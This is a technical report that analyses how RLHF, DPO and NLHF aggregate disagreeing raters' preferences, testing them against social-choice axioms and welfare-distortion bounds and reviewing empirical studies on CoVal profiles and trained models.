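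Preference matching requires a rule to return the distribution that reproduces every pairwise split among raters, whenever one exists. Under that distribution, the odds of the model giving y instead of z equal the odds that a rater prefers y to z. Such a distribution exists exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model. RLHF satisfies preference matching because its fitted scores then match the raters' choices.

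Preference equivalence requires equal probabilities for responses that are symmetric in the profile, such as the three responses in a symmetric Condorcet cycle. Taken literally, the definition would make all responses equally likely in every profile, because swapping the names of two responses always gives an equivalent profile. Presumably, the requirement is meant to apply only when some renaming turns one response into the other and leaves the profile unchanged. RLHF meets this version because its loss treats all raters and all responses alike.

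Group preference matching covers profiles that the Bradley–Terry model can't represent. It divides the raters into groups that each fit the model, finds each group's matching distribution, and averages these distributions, weighted by group size. If every rater is a separate group, each response's probability is its share of first places. Xiao and colleagues state that every valid division gives the same result, but this is false if a group counts as fitting the model whenever its pairwise splits do. For example, two raters who rank the responses A, B, C and C, B, A are evenly split on every pair. Treating them as one group gives each response a probability of one third, while treating them as two groups gives A and C one half each.

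RLHF fails group preference matching. In the five-rater profile, 60% of raters rank A first, 40% rank B first and none rank C first. The fitted scores instead give A 38%, B 51% and C 11%.

All these results come from converting the reward model's scores directly into probabilities, which is equivalent to training from a uniform reference policy with β = 1. Stronger optimization, meaning a higher β, also breaks preference matching. With a 60–40 split in favor of A, the policy gives A 88% of the time at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10, so a strongly optimized model almost always gives the majority's response.

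Mixing responses also gives users no more utility on average than always giving the best one, because a mixture's average utility is the weighted average of its responses' utilities. If 60% of users prefer A and the rest prefer B, a model that always gives A has a 60% chance of giving a random user the response they prefer. If it mixes 60–40, the chance falls to 52% (0.6² + 0.4²). If the minority cares so much more about the outcome that mixing beats always giving A, then always giving B is better still.

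Mixing therefore needs another justification, such as fairness to the minority or variety over repeated use. Halpern and colleagues think variety is particularly valuable in creative work. Mixing is hard to defend on questions with a right answer. If 40% of raters mistakenly prefer an answer with the wrong dose of a medicine, the model shouldn't recommend that dose 40% of the time.

Often a better solution is to find out who is asking. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example with two equally common types of user and two responses. One type values the first response at 1 and the second at 0, and the other type does the reverse. Every policy that doesn't use the user's type has an average utility of 0.5, while one that does can reach 1.

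### Giving each group its share

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turns the idea of a fair mixture into an axiom called population-proportional alignment. If a share w of raters rank a response first, the policy must produce it with probability at least α · w, where α is positive and may depend on the profile. With α = 1, the probability of each group's top response equals the group's share of raters.

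No rule can satisfy both proportionality and Condorcet consistency. If preferences split 60–40 between A and B, Condorcet consistency requires B's probability to be zero, but proportionality requires it to be positive. This conflict is a good reason to take the reply seriously, because a developer who wants proportional outcomes has to violate Condorcet consistency deliberately.

Random dictatorship, which follows the first choice of a randomly chosen rater, is perfectly proportional. But pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out. If one rater ranks the responses A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, every pair is evenly split. Every pair is also evenly split if the rankings are B, A, C and C, A, B. The first choices are A and C in one case and B and C in the other, so no method that uses only the pairwise splits can be proportional in both.

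Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper bounds. Anyone who ranks a response first also prefers it to every rival, so a response's share of first places can't exceed its share of votes in its worst pairwise comparison. Their method gives each response a probability in proportion to this bound. For the five raters, the bounds are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, which happen to equal their shares of first places. The guarantee is weaker in general, because with M responses, no method based on pairwise comparisons can achieve an α above 2/M on every profile.

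The researchers tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The policies from RLHF and NLHF beat a randomly chosen film in 78% and 77% of comparisons, but some groups' favourite films had no chance of being recommended. The proportional method gave every film at least 49% of its due share, but won only 60% of comparisons.

The trade-off was smaller when Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters, using labels from GPT-4.1 instead of human raters. When groups preferred different writing styles, the proportional method beat the original model 84% of the time, compared with 85% for DPO. The worst-served group got 50% of its due share with the proportional method and 38% with DPO. They warn that GPT-4.1 also classified the responses, which added noise and may have hidden part of the trade-off.

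### When disagreement is error

Much of this will seem irrelevant to someone who sees preference labels as measurements. On the estimation view, there is a fact about which response is better, and raters disagree because they sometimes get it wrong. Halpern and colleagues say that the standard approach to reward learning implicitly assumes this, since it treats raters as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise. If so, a reward model should be accurate, which sometimes means going against the majority of raters.

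In the five-rater profile, for example, three raters prefer A to B, which is weak evidence that A is better. But all five prefer B to C and only three prefer A to C, which is indirect evidence for B. If raters' errors follow the Bradley–Terry model, the scores that best fit the choices rank B first. The evidence is slight, since these scores make the choices only about 8% more probable than the best scores that tie A and B. Still, on this view, ranking B first is a reasonable inference from limited data, even though it violates pairwise majority consistency.

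But this conclusion depends on how raters make errors. If each rater instead judges every pair correctly with the same probability, above one half, and the errors are independent, the most probable ranking is the one that agrees with the most individual judgments. A, B, C agrees with 11 of the 15 judgments and B, A, C with 10, so the majority ranking is the most probable. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, cite a 2005 proof by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that any voting rule based on scores for positions in a ranking gives the most likely answer under some model of the errors. The estimation view therefore still requires a choice between voting rules, but the choice becomes partly empirical, because researchers can study what kinds of error raters make.

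This view is plausible for tasks such as judging whether a proof is valid, whether a program works, or whether a summary matches its source. Raters miss bugs and read carelessly, and more careful checking would settle most of their disagreements. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the standard methods have worked well where evaluators largely agree.

The reply is much less plausible for questions such as whether people should stop eating beef. Ge and colleagues present their axioms partly as tests of fairness, and fairness matters only if raters' interests or values can conflict. Halpern and colleagues argue that where raters inherently disagree, fitting a reward model settles trade-offs between their values, even though the procedure looks purely statistical.

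The two views predict different things about the labels. If disagreement among raters is error, it should shrink when they have more time or better tools, and it shouldn't depend much on who they are. In the Pell Grant example, disagreement varies with income, and rereading the responses wouldn't remove it. Many prompts involve both kinds of disagreement. A medical question may have a correct answer about the drug but no agreed answer about how cautious the advice should be.

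Either way, the estimation view doesn't justify reversing a unanimous preference. When all the raters agree, there is no disagreement to explain as error, and their agreement is usually the best evidence available. It can mislead if they share a bias, such as a liking for confident answers. But a reward model that reverses their preference because of the geometry of its features isn't correcting that bias.

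### How much welfare training can lose

The last version of the reply is that a method should be judged by how well off it leaves people. Gölz and colleagues measure this with distortion, an idea Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced to voting theory in 2006. Distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the trained policy, in the worst case over all populations of users. A distortion of 2 means training can lose up to half of the achievable utility.

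Each user values each response somewhere between 0 and 1, and different users can have completely different values. A user with utilities u(y) and u(z) chooses y with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))).

Here η measures how sharply choices follow utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, but this report uses β for the strength of optimization.) If someone has a 1% chance of choosing their least favourite response over their favourite, η is about 4.6.

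With unlimited comparisons, but only one from each user, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D(η) = (η/2) · (1 + exp(−η)) / (1 − exp(−η)),

which is close to η/2 when η is large. At η = 4.6 it is about 2.34. The results for each method are:

| Method | Policy free to leave the reference policy | Limit on leaving the reference policy |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry training | At least about η for large η, at most D(η)² | Can grow exponentially with η |
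| NLHF | D(η), the best possible | D(η), the best possible |

Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons understate strong preferences. At η = 4.6, a utility difference of 0.01 raises the chance of choosing the better response from 50% to about 51.15%. A difference of 1, which is a hundred times larger, raises it to 99%, a change only about 43 times as large. Suppose 2.3% of users value one special response at 1 and every other response at 0, while the remaining users value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.01. Every pair then splits evenly, so no method can identify the special response from the comparisons, although its average value is about 2.3 times that of any other.

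The proof for NLHF uses two straight lines that bound the curve σ. Let U(y) be the average utility of y, and let P(y, z) be the share of comparisons that y wins against z. The slope of σ at zero is L = 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η, which is smaller. Then

P(y, z) − 1/2 ≤ η · (L · U(y) − ℓ · U(z)).

This also holds on average when y and z come from two policies. The NLHF policy wins at least half its comparisons with any permitted policy, including the one with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is then at least zero, so the best policy's utility is at most L/ℓ times that of the NLHF policy, and L/ℓ equals D(η).

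The corresponding argument for Bradley–Terry training is weaker. The response with the top Borda score does well on average against the responses in the sample, but may lose to the best one. Gölz and colleagues therefore compare each of these two responses with the average response, applying the inequality twice, and get a bound of D(η)², or about 5.5 at η = 4.6.

### What welfare implies for the axioms

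A welfare test still rules out violations of Pareto optimality. If everyone gets more utility from y than from z, y has the higher average utility, so a reward that ranks z higher fails both tests. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) justify adding up utilities with a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. One of the theorem's premises is a Pareto condition, that society should be indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. So anyone who relies on Harsanyi's theorem to put welfare first already accepts a Pareto axiom.

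Majority conditions conflict with welfare in some profiles, because a majority can have weak preferences. But the inequality above also supports these conditions on welfare grounds. A Condorcet winner wins at least half its comparisons with the best response, so its average utility is at least 1/D(η) of the maximum, or 43% at η = 4.6. The general bound for Borda's winner guarantees only 18%. These are worst-case guarantees, and Borda's winner may well be the better choice in a particular profile. Still, they give a developer who cares only about welfare some reason to prefer a Condorcet-consistent rule.

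The exponential result shows how overruling a majority can be costly. Here is a small instance of the construction that Gölz and colleagues use, with η = 4.6 and three responses:

| Response | Value to 95% of users | Value to 5% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.22 | 0 | 0.21 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
| c | 1 | 0 | 0.95 |

Suppose the developer samples c for comparison 99 times as often as a or b, but the reference policy almost never produces c, and the trained policy must stay too close to the reference policy to produce it either. That leaves a and b as the possible outputs. Users choose a over b 70% of the time, but b wins 5.9% of its comparisons with c, while a wins only 5.1%. Since comparisons with c dominate the data, b gets the higher reward. With enough optimization, the trained policy mostly produces b, which provides about three quarters less utility than a would.

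This requires raters to compare responses that the model hardly ever produces, but developers often sample the responses from the reference policy itself. In that case, the distortion can reach at least about η, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how much larger it can be.

The welfare argument for majority conditions also depends on people choosing noisily. Suppose 51% of users value A at 0.01 and B at 0, while 49% value B at 1 and A at 0. B is then worth almost a hundred times as much as A on average. At η = 4.6, the first group chooses almost at random, so B wins about 73% of comparisons and is the Condorcet winner. If everyone always chose the response they valued more, A would win 51% to 49% however weak the majority's preference was, so the ratio of B's average value to A's could be arbitrarily large.

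In that classical setting, Borda's rule and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion. The best deterministic rule is plurality, which counts only first choices, though few voting theorists recommend it. Gölz and colleagues see such results as a drawback of the classical framework. They also show that the ranking of voting rules under a welfare test can change greatly depending on how people choose.

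Average utility is also a limited test, because it requires a common scale for different people's utilities and ignores how utility is distributed. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but many people would prefer the first. One comparison per rater isn't enough to tell which response distributes utility more equally, although two per rater can be enough under some structural assumptions.

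The guarantee for NLHF applies to the population as a whole, not to groups within it. Brodkey and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the bound D(η) for every group on a list at once, even if the groups overlap, provided that the model is given each user's group memberships. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison from each person. On average, the worst-served group's best fixed policy would have given it 28% more utility than NLHF did, but only 8% more than the new algorithm did. Wojtowicz and colleagues instead maximise average welfare subject to limits on the harm to any person or group.

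### Rules compete on several axioms at once

Rejecting one axiom doesn't excuse a rule's other failures. A developer may reject pairwise majority consistency because they think a good compromise should beat a narrow majority's favourite. That doesn't justify the result in the reversed six-response example, where the policy at β = 10 mostly produces c′ although every rater prefers c to c′. The policy serves none of the goals considered here. A proportional policy would never produce c′, because nobody ranks it first, and c has a higher average utility than c′.

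Pareto optimality carries over easily to distributions. Kim and colleagues require the policy to favour one response over another if everyone prefers it. Borda's rule, NLHF, random dictatorship and their own method all satisfy this when scores are unconstrained.

These rules differ on other axioms:

| Rule | Always gives a Condorcet winner | Monotonic | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda's rule (RLHF with free scores and no penalty) | No | Yes | No |
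| NLHF without a penalty | Yes | No | No |
| Random dictatorship | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues' method | No | Yes | Yes |

Monotonicity requires that moving a response up in someone's ranking never make it less likely. NLHF can fail this when majorities form a cycle. Suppose two of five raters rank the responses A, B, C, and the other three rank them B, C, A; C, A, B; and C, B, A. Majorities of three to two prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so NLHF gives each response a probability of one third. Now the last rater moves A above B. A beats B by four to one, and the other majorities stay the same. NLHF now gives A 20%, B 20% and C 60%, so A has become less likely because a rater ranked it higher. This happens because the policy has to hold up against every opponent. A is now a stronger opponent, so the policy shifts toward C, which beats A.

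Another advantage of NLHF is that exact copies of a response don't affect the outcome, although Halpern and colleagues note that near-copies still can. A developer who switches from RLHF to NLHF therefore gains the majority condition, protection against exact copies and a better welfare guarantee, but loses monotonicity. Whether this is an improvement depends on which properties matter most for the model's use, so the developer can't judge it by a single axiom.

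### Axioms from outside voting theory

The properties that matter most may not be voting axioms. In *Axiomatic Choice*, Abramowitz and Mattei (2025) define an axiom more broadly, as any condition that separates acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones, where a decision consists of a profile, a rule and an outcome. The condition can concern the outcome alone, regardless of how people voted. For example, a developer could require that an admissions assistant always mention financial aid to a student who can't afford college. This requirement would prevent the Pell Grant harm, which no majority condition does.

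Abramowitz and Mattei also point out that comparisons may not capture the reasons people care about. A rater who objects to how a response treats a group can only record a preference for another response. If raters can give feedback in ordinary language, they can state the objection, but the developer then has to interpret it and decide whether it should change the reward or become a fixed limit on the model's behaviour.

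Their framework distinguishes Pareto-efficient rules from Pareto-optimal outcomes. A rule is not Pareto-efficient if it reverses a unanimous preference on any possible profile, even one that never occurs. An outcome is Pareto-optimal unless it reverses a preference that all the actual raters share. The theorems about RLHF concern the rule. A developer who cares only about what a particular model does can therefore accept a rule that isn't Pareto-efficient, as long as its outcomes are Pareto-optimal on the profiles that real raters produce.

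## What has been measured on real preferences and trained models

Holliday and colleagues studied how DPO and NLHF handle real raters' preference profiles. They combined the rankings in CoVal with the probabilities that real language models give to the responses, and calculated the policy each method should produce. Then they trained models to check the calculations. They tested monotonicity, involvement and commutativity. The evidence on Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, which they didn't test, comes from a different kind of experiment.

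### One rater's influence and the order of training

Monotonicity, as before, is about a rater who moves a response up, while involvement is about a rater who joins. Positive involvement requires that a new rater who ranks a response first does not make it less likely. Negative involvement requires that a new rater who ranks a response last does not make it more likely. If a method fails either involvement condition, a rater can sometimes help a favourite response by not taking part.

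Commutativity comes from the theory of belief updating, not from voting theory. It applies when a developer trains in two stages and uses the first stage's policy as the reference policy for the second. It requires that swapping the two stages' data leave the final policy unchanged.

In this study, β for DPO and τ for NLHF are the weight on the penalty, so a smaller value means stronger optimization. DPO's usual β of 0.1 corresponds to a β of 10 in the earlier examples.

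### Where the theory predicts failures

If u(y) is the exponential of a response's Bradley–Terry score, the best DPO policy is

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · u(y)^(1/β).

The factor u(y) depends only on the raters. Two stages of training multiply the reference policy by two such factors, and their order doesn't matter, so DPO is commutative. Two stages still differ from one stage on the pooled data, because training twice on the same profile applies its factor twice, whereas duplicating every rater in a single stage changes nothing. DPO is also monotone at every β, because moving a response up never lowers its strength relative to any rival.

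Holliday and colleagues prove with a small example that DPO violates involvement. Three raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as ACB, CAB and CBA. The fitted strengths are about 3.14 for A, 1 for B and 9.88 for C. A fourth rater then ranks them ABC, and the strengths become 3, 1 and 3. C loses most of its lead over B, as it should, but A's lead over B also shrinks, although the new rater prefers A to B.

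The new ranking raises A's wins from three to five and B's from one to two. Borda's rule adds points, so A gains more than B. Bradley–Terry strengths behave more like ratios, which favors B, because its wins double while A's grow by two-thirds.

Whether A becomes less likely depends on the reference policy. If it gives all three responses equal probability and β is 1, A rises from 22% to 43% because C falls so far. The violation appears when the reference policy gives C almost no probability. If A and B are equally likely under that policy and β is still 1, A falls from 76% to 75%. At β = 0.1, the strengths are raised to the tenth power, and the new rater cuts the odds of A against B by 37%. If the reference policy makes B 75,000 times as likely as A, A then falls from 56% to 44%.

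In NLHF, the adjustment to each response depends on the policy itself. Let m(y, π) be the average margin by which raters prefer y to a response drawn from π, counting the share who prefer y minus the share who prefer the other. The NLHF policy satisfies

π(y) proportional to π₀(y) · exp(m(y, π) / (2τ)).

Because m depends on π, moving y up in a rater's ranking can lower y's probability, as in the earlier cycle example. A larger τ weakens this effect. Holliday and colleagues prove that NLHF is monotone on every profile exactly when τ is at least 3/8. The threshold drops to 1/8 if every rater ranks all the responses.

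The two thresholds differ because the margins can be more inconsistent when different raters judge different pairs. For three responses, this inconsistency can be measured by adding the margins of A over B, B over C, and C over A. If every rater strictly ranks all three, each ranking contributes 1 or −1 to the sum, so the average over raters can't exceed 1. If different raters judge different pairs, all three margins can be 1 and the sum can reach 3. The stricter threshold of 3/8 therefore applies to datasets collected this way.

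Published training used far smaller penalties. When Munos and colleagues introduced NLHF, they tried values of τ from 0.005 to 0.02 and reported results for 0.008, about one-sixteenth of even the looser threshold. Violations are therefore possible at these settings, but the theorem doesn't give their frequency.

NLHF also fails commutativity. Suppose the reference policy gives A, B and C a third each, and one dataset contains a symmetric cycle in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Training on the cycle first changes nothing, since every response wins as often as it loses. Training next on one rater who ranks A first, B second and C third gives them probabilities of 58%, 25% and 17% at τ = 0.5. In the reverse order, the policy already favours A when it is trained on the cycle. C then gains because majorities prefer it to A, and the final probabilities are 59%, 22% and 19%.

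| Method | Monotone | Satisfies involvement | Commutative |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Yes | No | Yes |
| NLHF | Only if τ is at least 3/8 (1/8 with complete rankings) | No | No |
| Borda scores applied directly to the reference policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The method in the last row multiplies each response's reference probability by the exponential of its Borda score, times a constant. Holliday and colleagues give a training loss that implements this method after one pass over the data to compute the scores. A developer can therefore satisfy all three of these axioms, but a Condorcet winner may still lose.

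### Results on the CoVal profiles

The study used all 1,399 CoVal profiles and three base models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral-Nemo), which have had no preference training. The researchers computed the probability that each model would write the exact text of each of the four responses to a prompt, then scaled each model's four probabilities to add up to 1.

This makes the reference policy extremely lopsided, because small differences per token accumulate over a long text. If two 200-token responses differ by 0.1 in average log-probability per token, one is almost 500 million times as likely as the other.

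The researchers call a profile sensitive to a single voter if changing one rater's input can change a response's probability by at least 0.01. For monotonicity, the change is to move the response up or down in that rater's ranking. For involvement, it is to remove a rater who ranks the response first or last. A violation is a change of at least 0.01 in the wrong direction. Between 13 and 332 profiles were sensitive, depending on the method, model and penalty. The ranges in this table cover the three models:

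| Method and axiom | Profiles with a violation | Share of sensitive profiles | Share of all profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLHF, monotonicity (τ = 0.01) | 6–14 | 3.5–6.6% | 0.4–1.0% |
| NLHF, involvement (τ = 0.01) | 5–15 | 4.1–10.1% | 0.4–1.1% |
| DPO, involvement (β = 0.1) | 16–22 | 13.9–19.6% | 1.2–1.7% |

For DPO, "all profiles" means the 1,320 on which its loss has a minimum. In most cases, the median violation changed a probability by 0.05 to 0.1, which is a lot for one rater among about 17. Some violations were much larger.

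A stronger penalty removes NLHF's violations. At τ = 0.05, NLHF never violated monotonicity and violated involvement only once. At τ = 0.1, it violated neither. The theorem's threshold of 1/8 is therefore somewhat higher than needed for these data.

DPO's violations are most common at intermediate penalties. They occur in 22% of sensitive profiles at β = 0.5 and in almost none at β = 0.005. They are probably rare when the penalty is near zero because DPO then gives nearly all the probability to the response with the highest Borda score, and Borda's rule satisfies involvement. The violations come from the interaction between the scores and the reference policy.

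In one extreme example of that interaction, Mistral-Nemo gave response c about 99.99997% of the reference probability and response b about 1 part in 77 trillion. Without one of the raters, DPO at β = 0.1 would raise b's probability to 87%. Adding that rater, who ranks b first, lowers it to 27%.

Response b can overcome such a deficit only if the fitted scores imply that about 97% of raters prefer it to c. The policy is then balanced between a base model that is almost certain of c and raters who overwhelmingly reject it. The new rater reduces the odds of b by a factor of 19. This requires b's strength to fall by only about a quarter relative to its main rival, because β = 0.1 raises strengths to the tenth power, and 1.34 to the tenth power is about 19.

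In one example of negative involvement, adding a rater who ranks a response last raises that response's probability from 7% to 99.9%. The reference model, Qwen2.5, had assigned the response almost all the probability. The response's probability can rise only because the new ranking lowers a rival's fitted strength by more than it lowers the response's.

When all four responses had equal reference probability, DPO's violations were negligible, but NLHF's were still large. In one profile, moving a response up a single rater's ranking lowered its probability from 73% to 53%. In another, adding a rater who ranked a response first lowered that response's probability from 23% to 4%.

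They also repeated the counts with a reference policy made less lopsided by taking the square root of the odds between responses. The rates were similar, though some violations became smaller. This correction is mild, because a response that started at one part in 77 trillion still has a probability of only about one in nine million.

### Order effects in staged training

To test commutativity, the researchers split each profile's raters into two groups and calculated the result of training on the groups in each order. They measured the difference between the two resulting policies on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no response in common). At τ = 0.01, the order changed NLHF's policy by at least 0.01 in about 18–21% of all profiles. Among those profiles, the median difference was at least 0.35 for each model.

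In one profile, Mistral-Nemo ends up giving virtually all the probability to one response in one order and to a different response in the other. An equal reference policy doesn't prevent this. In another profile, one response gets 98% of the probability in one order, and a different response gets almost 100% in the reverse order.

The 18–21% figure is a lower bound on how often a bad split exists, because the researchers skipped profiles with more than 12 distinct rankings and always kept raters with the same ranking together. But a profile is counted if even one split produces a difference, and there are 2,047 ways to divide 12 rankings into two groups, so a random split would produce a difference less often.

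Developers are also unlikely to split one prompt's raters between two stages. Real training stages mostly use different prompts, which can't affect each other in these calculations. These order effects therefore matter in practice only if what a model learns on one prompt carries over to similar ones.

DPO's commutativity assumes that the data for both stages are fixed in advance. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analysed training in rounds, where each round's policy helps write the responses that raters compare next and also updates the reference policy. It studied identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of DPO that doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model. With strong optimization and cyclic preferences, the policy can oscillate indefinitely. The paper found similar behaviour for DPO, so DPO can be unstable when its own outputs determine the later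 data, even though it passes the commutativity test.

Chen and colleagues also proved that, for any fixed way of sampling responses, there are profiles in which IPO doesn't give the Condorcet winner the largest boost. IPO does preserve the majority ranking if preferences are strongly transitive, meaning that whenever majorities prefer one response to a second and the second to a third, the majority for the first over the third is at least as large as either of those. The five-rater profile fails this condition because everyone prefers B to C but only 60% prefer A to C.

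### Which rate to use

DPO's 16 to 22 violations of involvement amount to a rate of either 14–20% or 1–2%, depending on the denominator. Holliday and colleagues prefer the higher figure, arguing that it is hardly reassuring if violations are rare only because one rater rarely affects the result.

There is good reason to agree with them, because at β = 0.1 the calculated DPO policy differed noticeably from the reference policy on only 154 to 199 of the 1,320 profiles. On the rest, the base model favoured one response so heavily that 17 people's rankings made almost no difference. Including these profiles lowers the overall failure rate, even though they don't test whether DPO fails. As a share of the profiles where training noticeably changed the policy, the rate would be roughly 11%.

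The overall rate also depends on panel size. A single rater has less influence among 1,000 than among 17, so larger panels would have fewer sensitive profiles and therefore fewer violations. The conditional rate may carry over better to other datasets, but nobody has shown this.

The conditional rate of 15% is a share of profiles, and a profile counts as a violation if even one of its raters pushes the policy the wrong way. A profile with one such rater out of eleven counts the same as a profile in which all eleven do so. The share of individual contributions that backfire is probably lower, and it is the more natural measure for someone deciding whether to take part.

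Even the overall rate overestimates how often a user would notice these failures. It describes a choice among four fixed texts, which a model would almost never write word for word, and CoVal's prompts are more divisive than ordinary ones. The conditional rate is better for comparing methods, and the overall rate is a rough ceiling on how often these particular failures would affect an answer in a setting like CoVal's.

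### Whether trained models behave as calculated

Holliday and colleagues ran DPO separately on each profile where they expected a noticeable change, for a total of 520 runs across the three models. Each run trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the base model. The resulting probabilities closely matched the calculated ones, and DPO reproduced 65 of the 67 predicted violations of involvement.

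These runs show that the violations occur in trained models and not only in the formula. But a model trained on one profile has little else to learn, so it can reach the calculated optimum almost exactly. In normal training, thousands of prompts share the same weights, so a model may not get as close.

The researchers trained a single adapter for Qwen2.5 on all 154 of its profiles at once. The model's probabilities moved further from the calculated ones, especially on profiles where the calculations called for a large change. On some profiles, the most likely response was no longer the predicted one. The comparison did not measure how many violations survived, and interference between prompts could remove some and create others.

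For NLHF, the researchers ran Nash-MD, the training algorithm that Munos and colleagues proposed, 715 times at τ = 0.01. The results mostly agreed well with the formula, except in some extreme cases where the formula gave nearly all the probability to a response that raters strongly supported but that had almost no probability under the base model. In those cases, training moved towards a response that was more likely at the start, and no change of settings fixed this. A plausible explanation is that the algorithm learns from responses it samples, and it hardly ever samples one with a probability near zero.

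Nash-MD training produced the violations predicted for NLHF less reliably than DPO training produced those predicted for DPO. Violations of monotonicity and involvement were infrequent and mostly small, but large order effects appeared in at least a third of the predicted cases. Holliday and colleagues point out that this is only partly good news for Nash-MD, because a trained policy that doesn't match the NLHF policy may not have NLHF's attractive properties either.

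### Reversals of unanimous and majority preferences

The CoVal calculations treat the four responses as unrelated options, so they leave out generalization between responses. Holliday and colleagues did this to isolate the effect of aggregation, but it also means the calculations can't detect the unanimity failures that come from shared parameters.

*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* counts such failures. The data come from a Google DeepMind experiment in which people in groups of five each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a discussion topic. The researchers sampled 500 of these groups, represented each of the 2,000 statements by 768 features from a standard text-embedding model, and fitted one linear reward to all the rankings with the Bradley–Terry loss.

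The fitted reward reversed 2.2% of the unanimous preferences and 22.7% of the other majority preferences. The overall rate was 17.5%, so about a quarter of the pairs must have been unanimous. This means the reward reversed roughly 17 out of 760 unanimous preferences.

The researchers also developed a method that chooses the weights to order as many of these pairs correctly as possible. It reversed only 0.4% of the unanimous preferences and 1.7% of the other majority preferences. A linear reward could therefore have matched nearly all of them, so the features alone don't explain the Bradley–Terry result.

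Using fewer features changes the picture:

| Features | Unanimous pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Unanimous pairs reversed, new method | Other majority pairs reversed, Bradley–Terry | Other majority pairs reversed, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8.3% | 9.3% | 31.4% | 28.2% |
| 250 | 6.3% | 8.0% | 29.7% | 24.7% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 16.1% |
| 768 | 2.2% | 0.4% | 22.7% | 1.7% |

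With 150 to 500 features, Bradley–Terry training reversed fewer unanimous preferences than the method designed to enforce the axioms. This makes sense because that method gives a 3–2 majority the same weight as a unanimous preference, while the Bradley–Terry loss counts every vote. When the reward can't satisfy everyone, Bradley–Terry training is therefore more likely to preserve the unanimous preferences.

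Unanimity failures fell by almost three quarters when the number of features rose from 150 to 768, while reversals of other majorities fell by less than a third. This fits the expectation that more expressive reward models will mostly eliminate unanimity failures but not the other reversals.

The 2.2% is an imperfect measure of the harm done by aggregation. The researchers limited each weight to between −1 and 1, and Hollender and Kraiczy's example with one rater shows that such a limit can reverse a preference even without disagreement. They also stopped the optimizer after at most 100 steps, which may have left the fit incomplete. They counted reversals on the pairs used for fitting, so the rate on new statements could be higher.

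Reversals of majorities are even harder to interpret, because some could come from Borda-style compromises and others from features that don't capture what people cared about. A 3–2 majority among five people is also weak evidence of what a larger population would prefer.

### The cost of imposing the axioms

To measure how much linear scores must change to satisfy both axioms completely, *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* adds a separate adjustment to each response's score and finds the smallest total adjustment that puts every unanimous and majority pair in the right order by at least a chosen margin. If the majorities form a cycle, the procedure drops enough majority pairs to break it but keeps every unanimous pair.

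The total adjustment was small, about 0.002 across all 2,000 statements, but its scale depends on the margin, which was only 0.00001. With m responses, the total never has to exceed the margin times m²/4, because one can ignore the features and space the responses evenly along the required ranking.

Such a small margin would also have almost no effect on a trained model, even though the reward would satisfy the axioms. Under strong optimization (β = 10 in the notation of the earlier examples), a reward difference of 0.00001 changes the odds between two responses by only 0.01%.

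Each adjustment belongs to one response in the dataset, so a developer couldn't use the adjustments on new responses. The researchers therefore drop them and keep only the linear part when they count reversals. They didn't train a language model on any of these rewards, so it is unknown how much helpfulness or accuracy a model would lose.

### Changing how labels combine

Other experiments have changed the labels, trained a language model on them, and measured different outcomes. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each of the 1,761 prompt–response pairs, and they gave different scores in 85% of cases.

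The researchers made five training sets from the toxicity ratings, using either every rating, the majority rating, the average rating, the first rater's rating, or only the cases where all raters agreed. They trained seven models on each set with DPO. Training on every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than training on the majority rating.

The experiment is evidence that how labels are combined can change a model's behaviour, and it counts somewhat against the proposal to replace individual votes with majority verdicts. But keeping every rating also provides about three times as many training examples as keeping one verdict per response, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more data from the effect of preserving disagreement. A model can also become less toxic without respecting more people's preferences.

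Ali and colleagues found that a five-point rating scale reduced toxicity about 22% more than a two-point scale. When they trained on toxicity and emotional awareness together, DPO reduced toxicity about eight times as much as GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. In that setting, the training algorithm mattered much more than how ratings were combined.

Another option is to give raters unequal weight. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each rater's reliability and weights their labels accordingly. The paper compares this method with ordinary DPO, using training data from 227 raters in MultiPref and testing the models on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges responses. The length-corrected win rate rose from 36.7% with DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and from 28.8% to 31.8% for a Mistral model with 7 billion.

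These gains fit the view that some disagreement is error. But the method learns reliability from the preference labels themselves, and someone with unusual values can look as unreliable as someone who wasn't paying attention. A higher score from one automated judge doesn't show whether the method removed mistakes or a minority's preferences.

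## Which measurement could settle the question

The existing experiments each cover only one or two of the steps between raters' preferences and what users read. A study that settled the question would follow the same prompts through all of them and measure four quantities:

- how often real preferences on realistic prompts form a pattern that training gets wrong;
- how many of these errors survive into the policy;
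- how much they change the probability of each response;
- how much worse off they leave the people affected.

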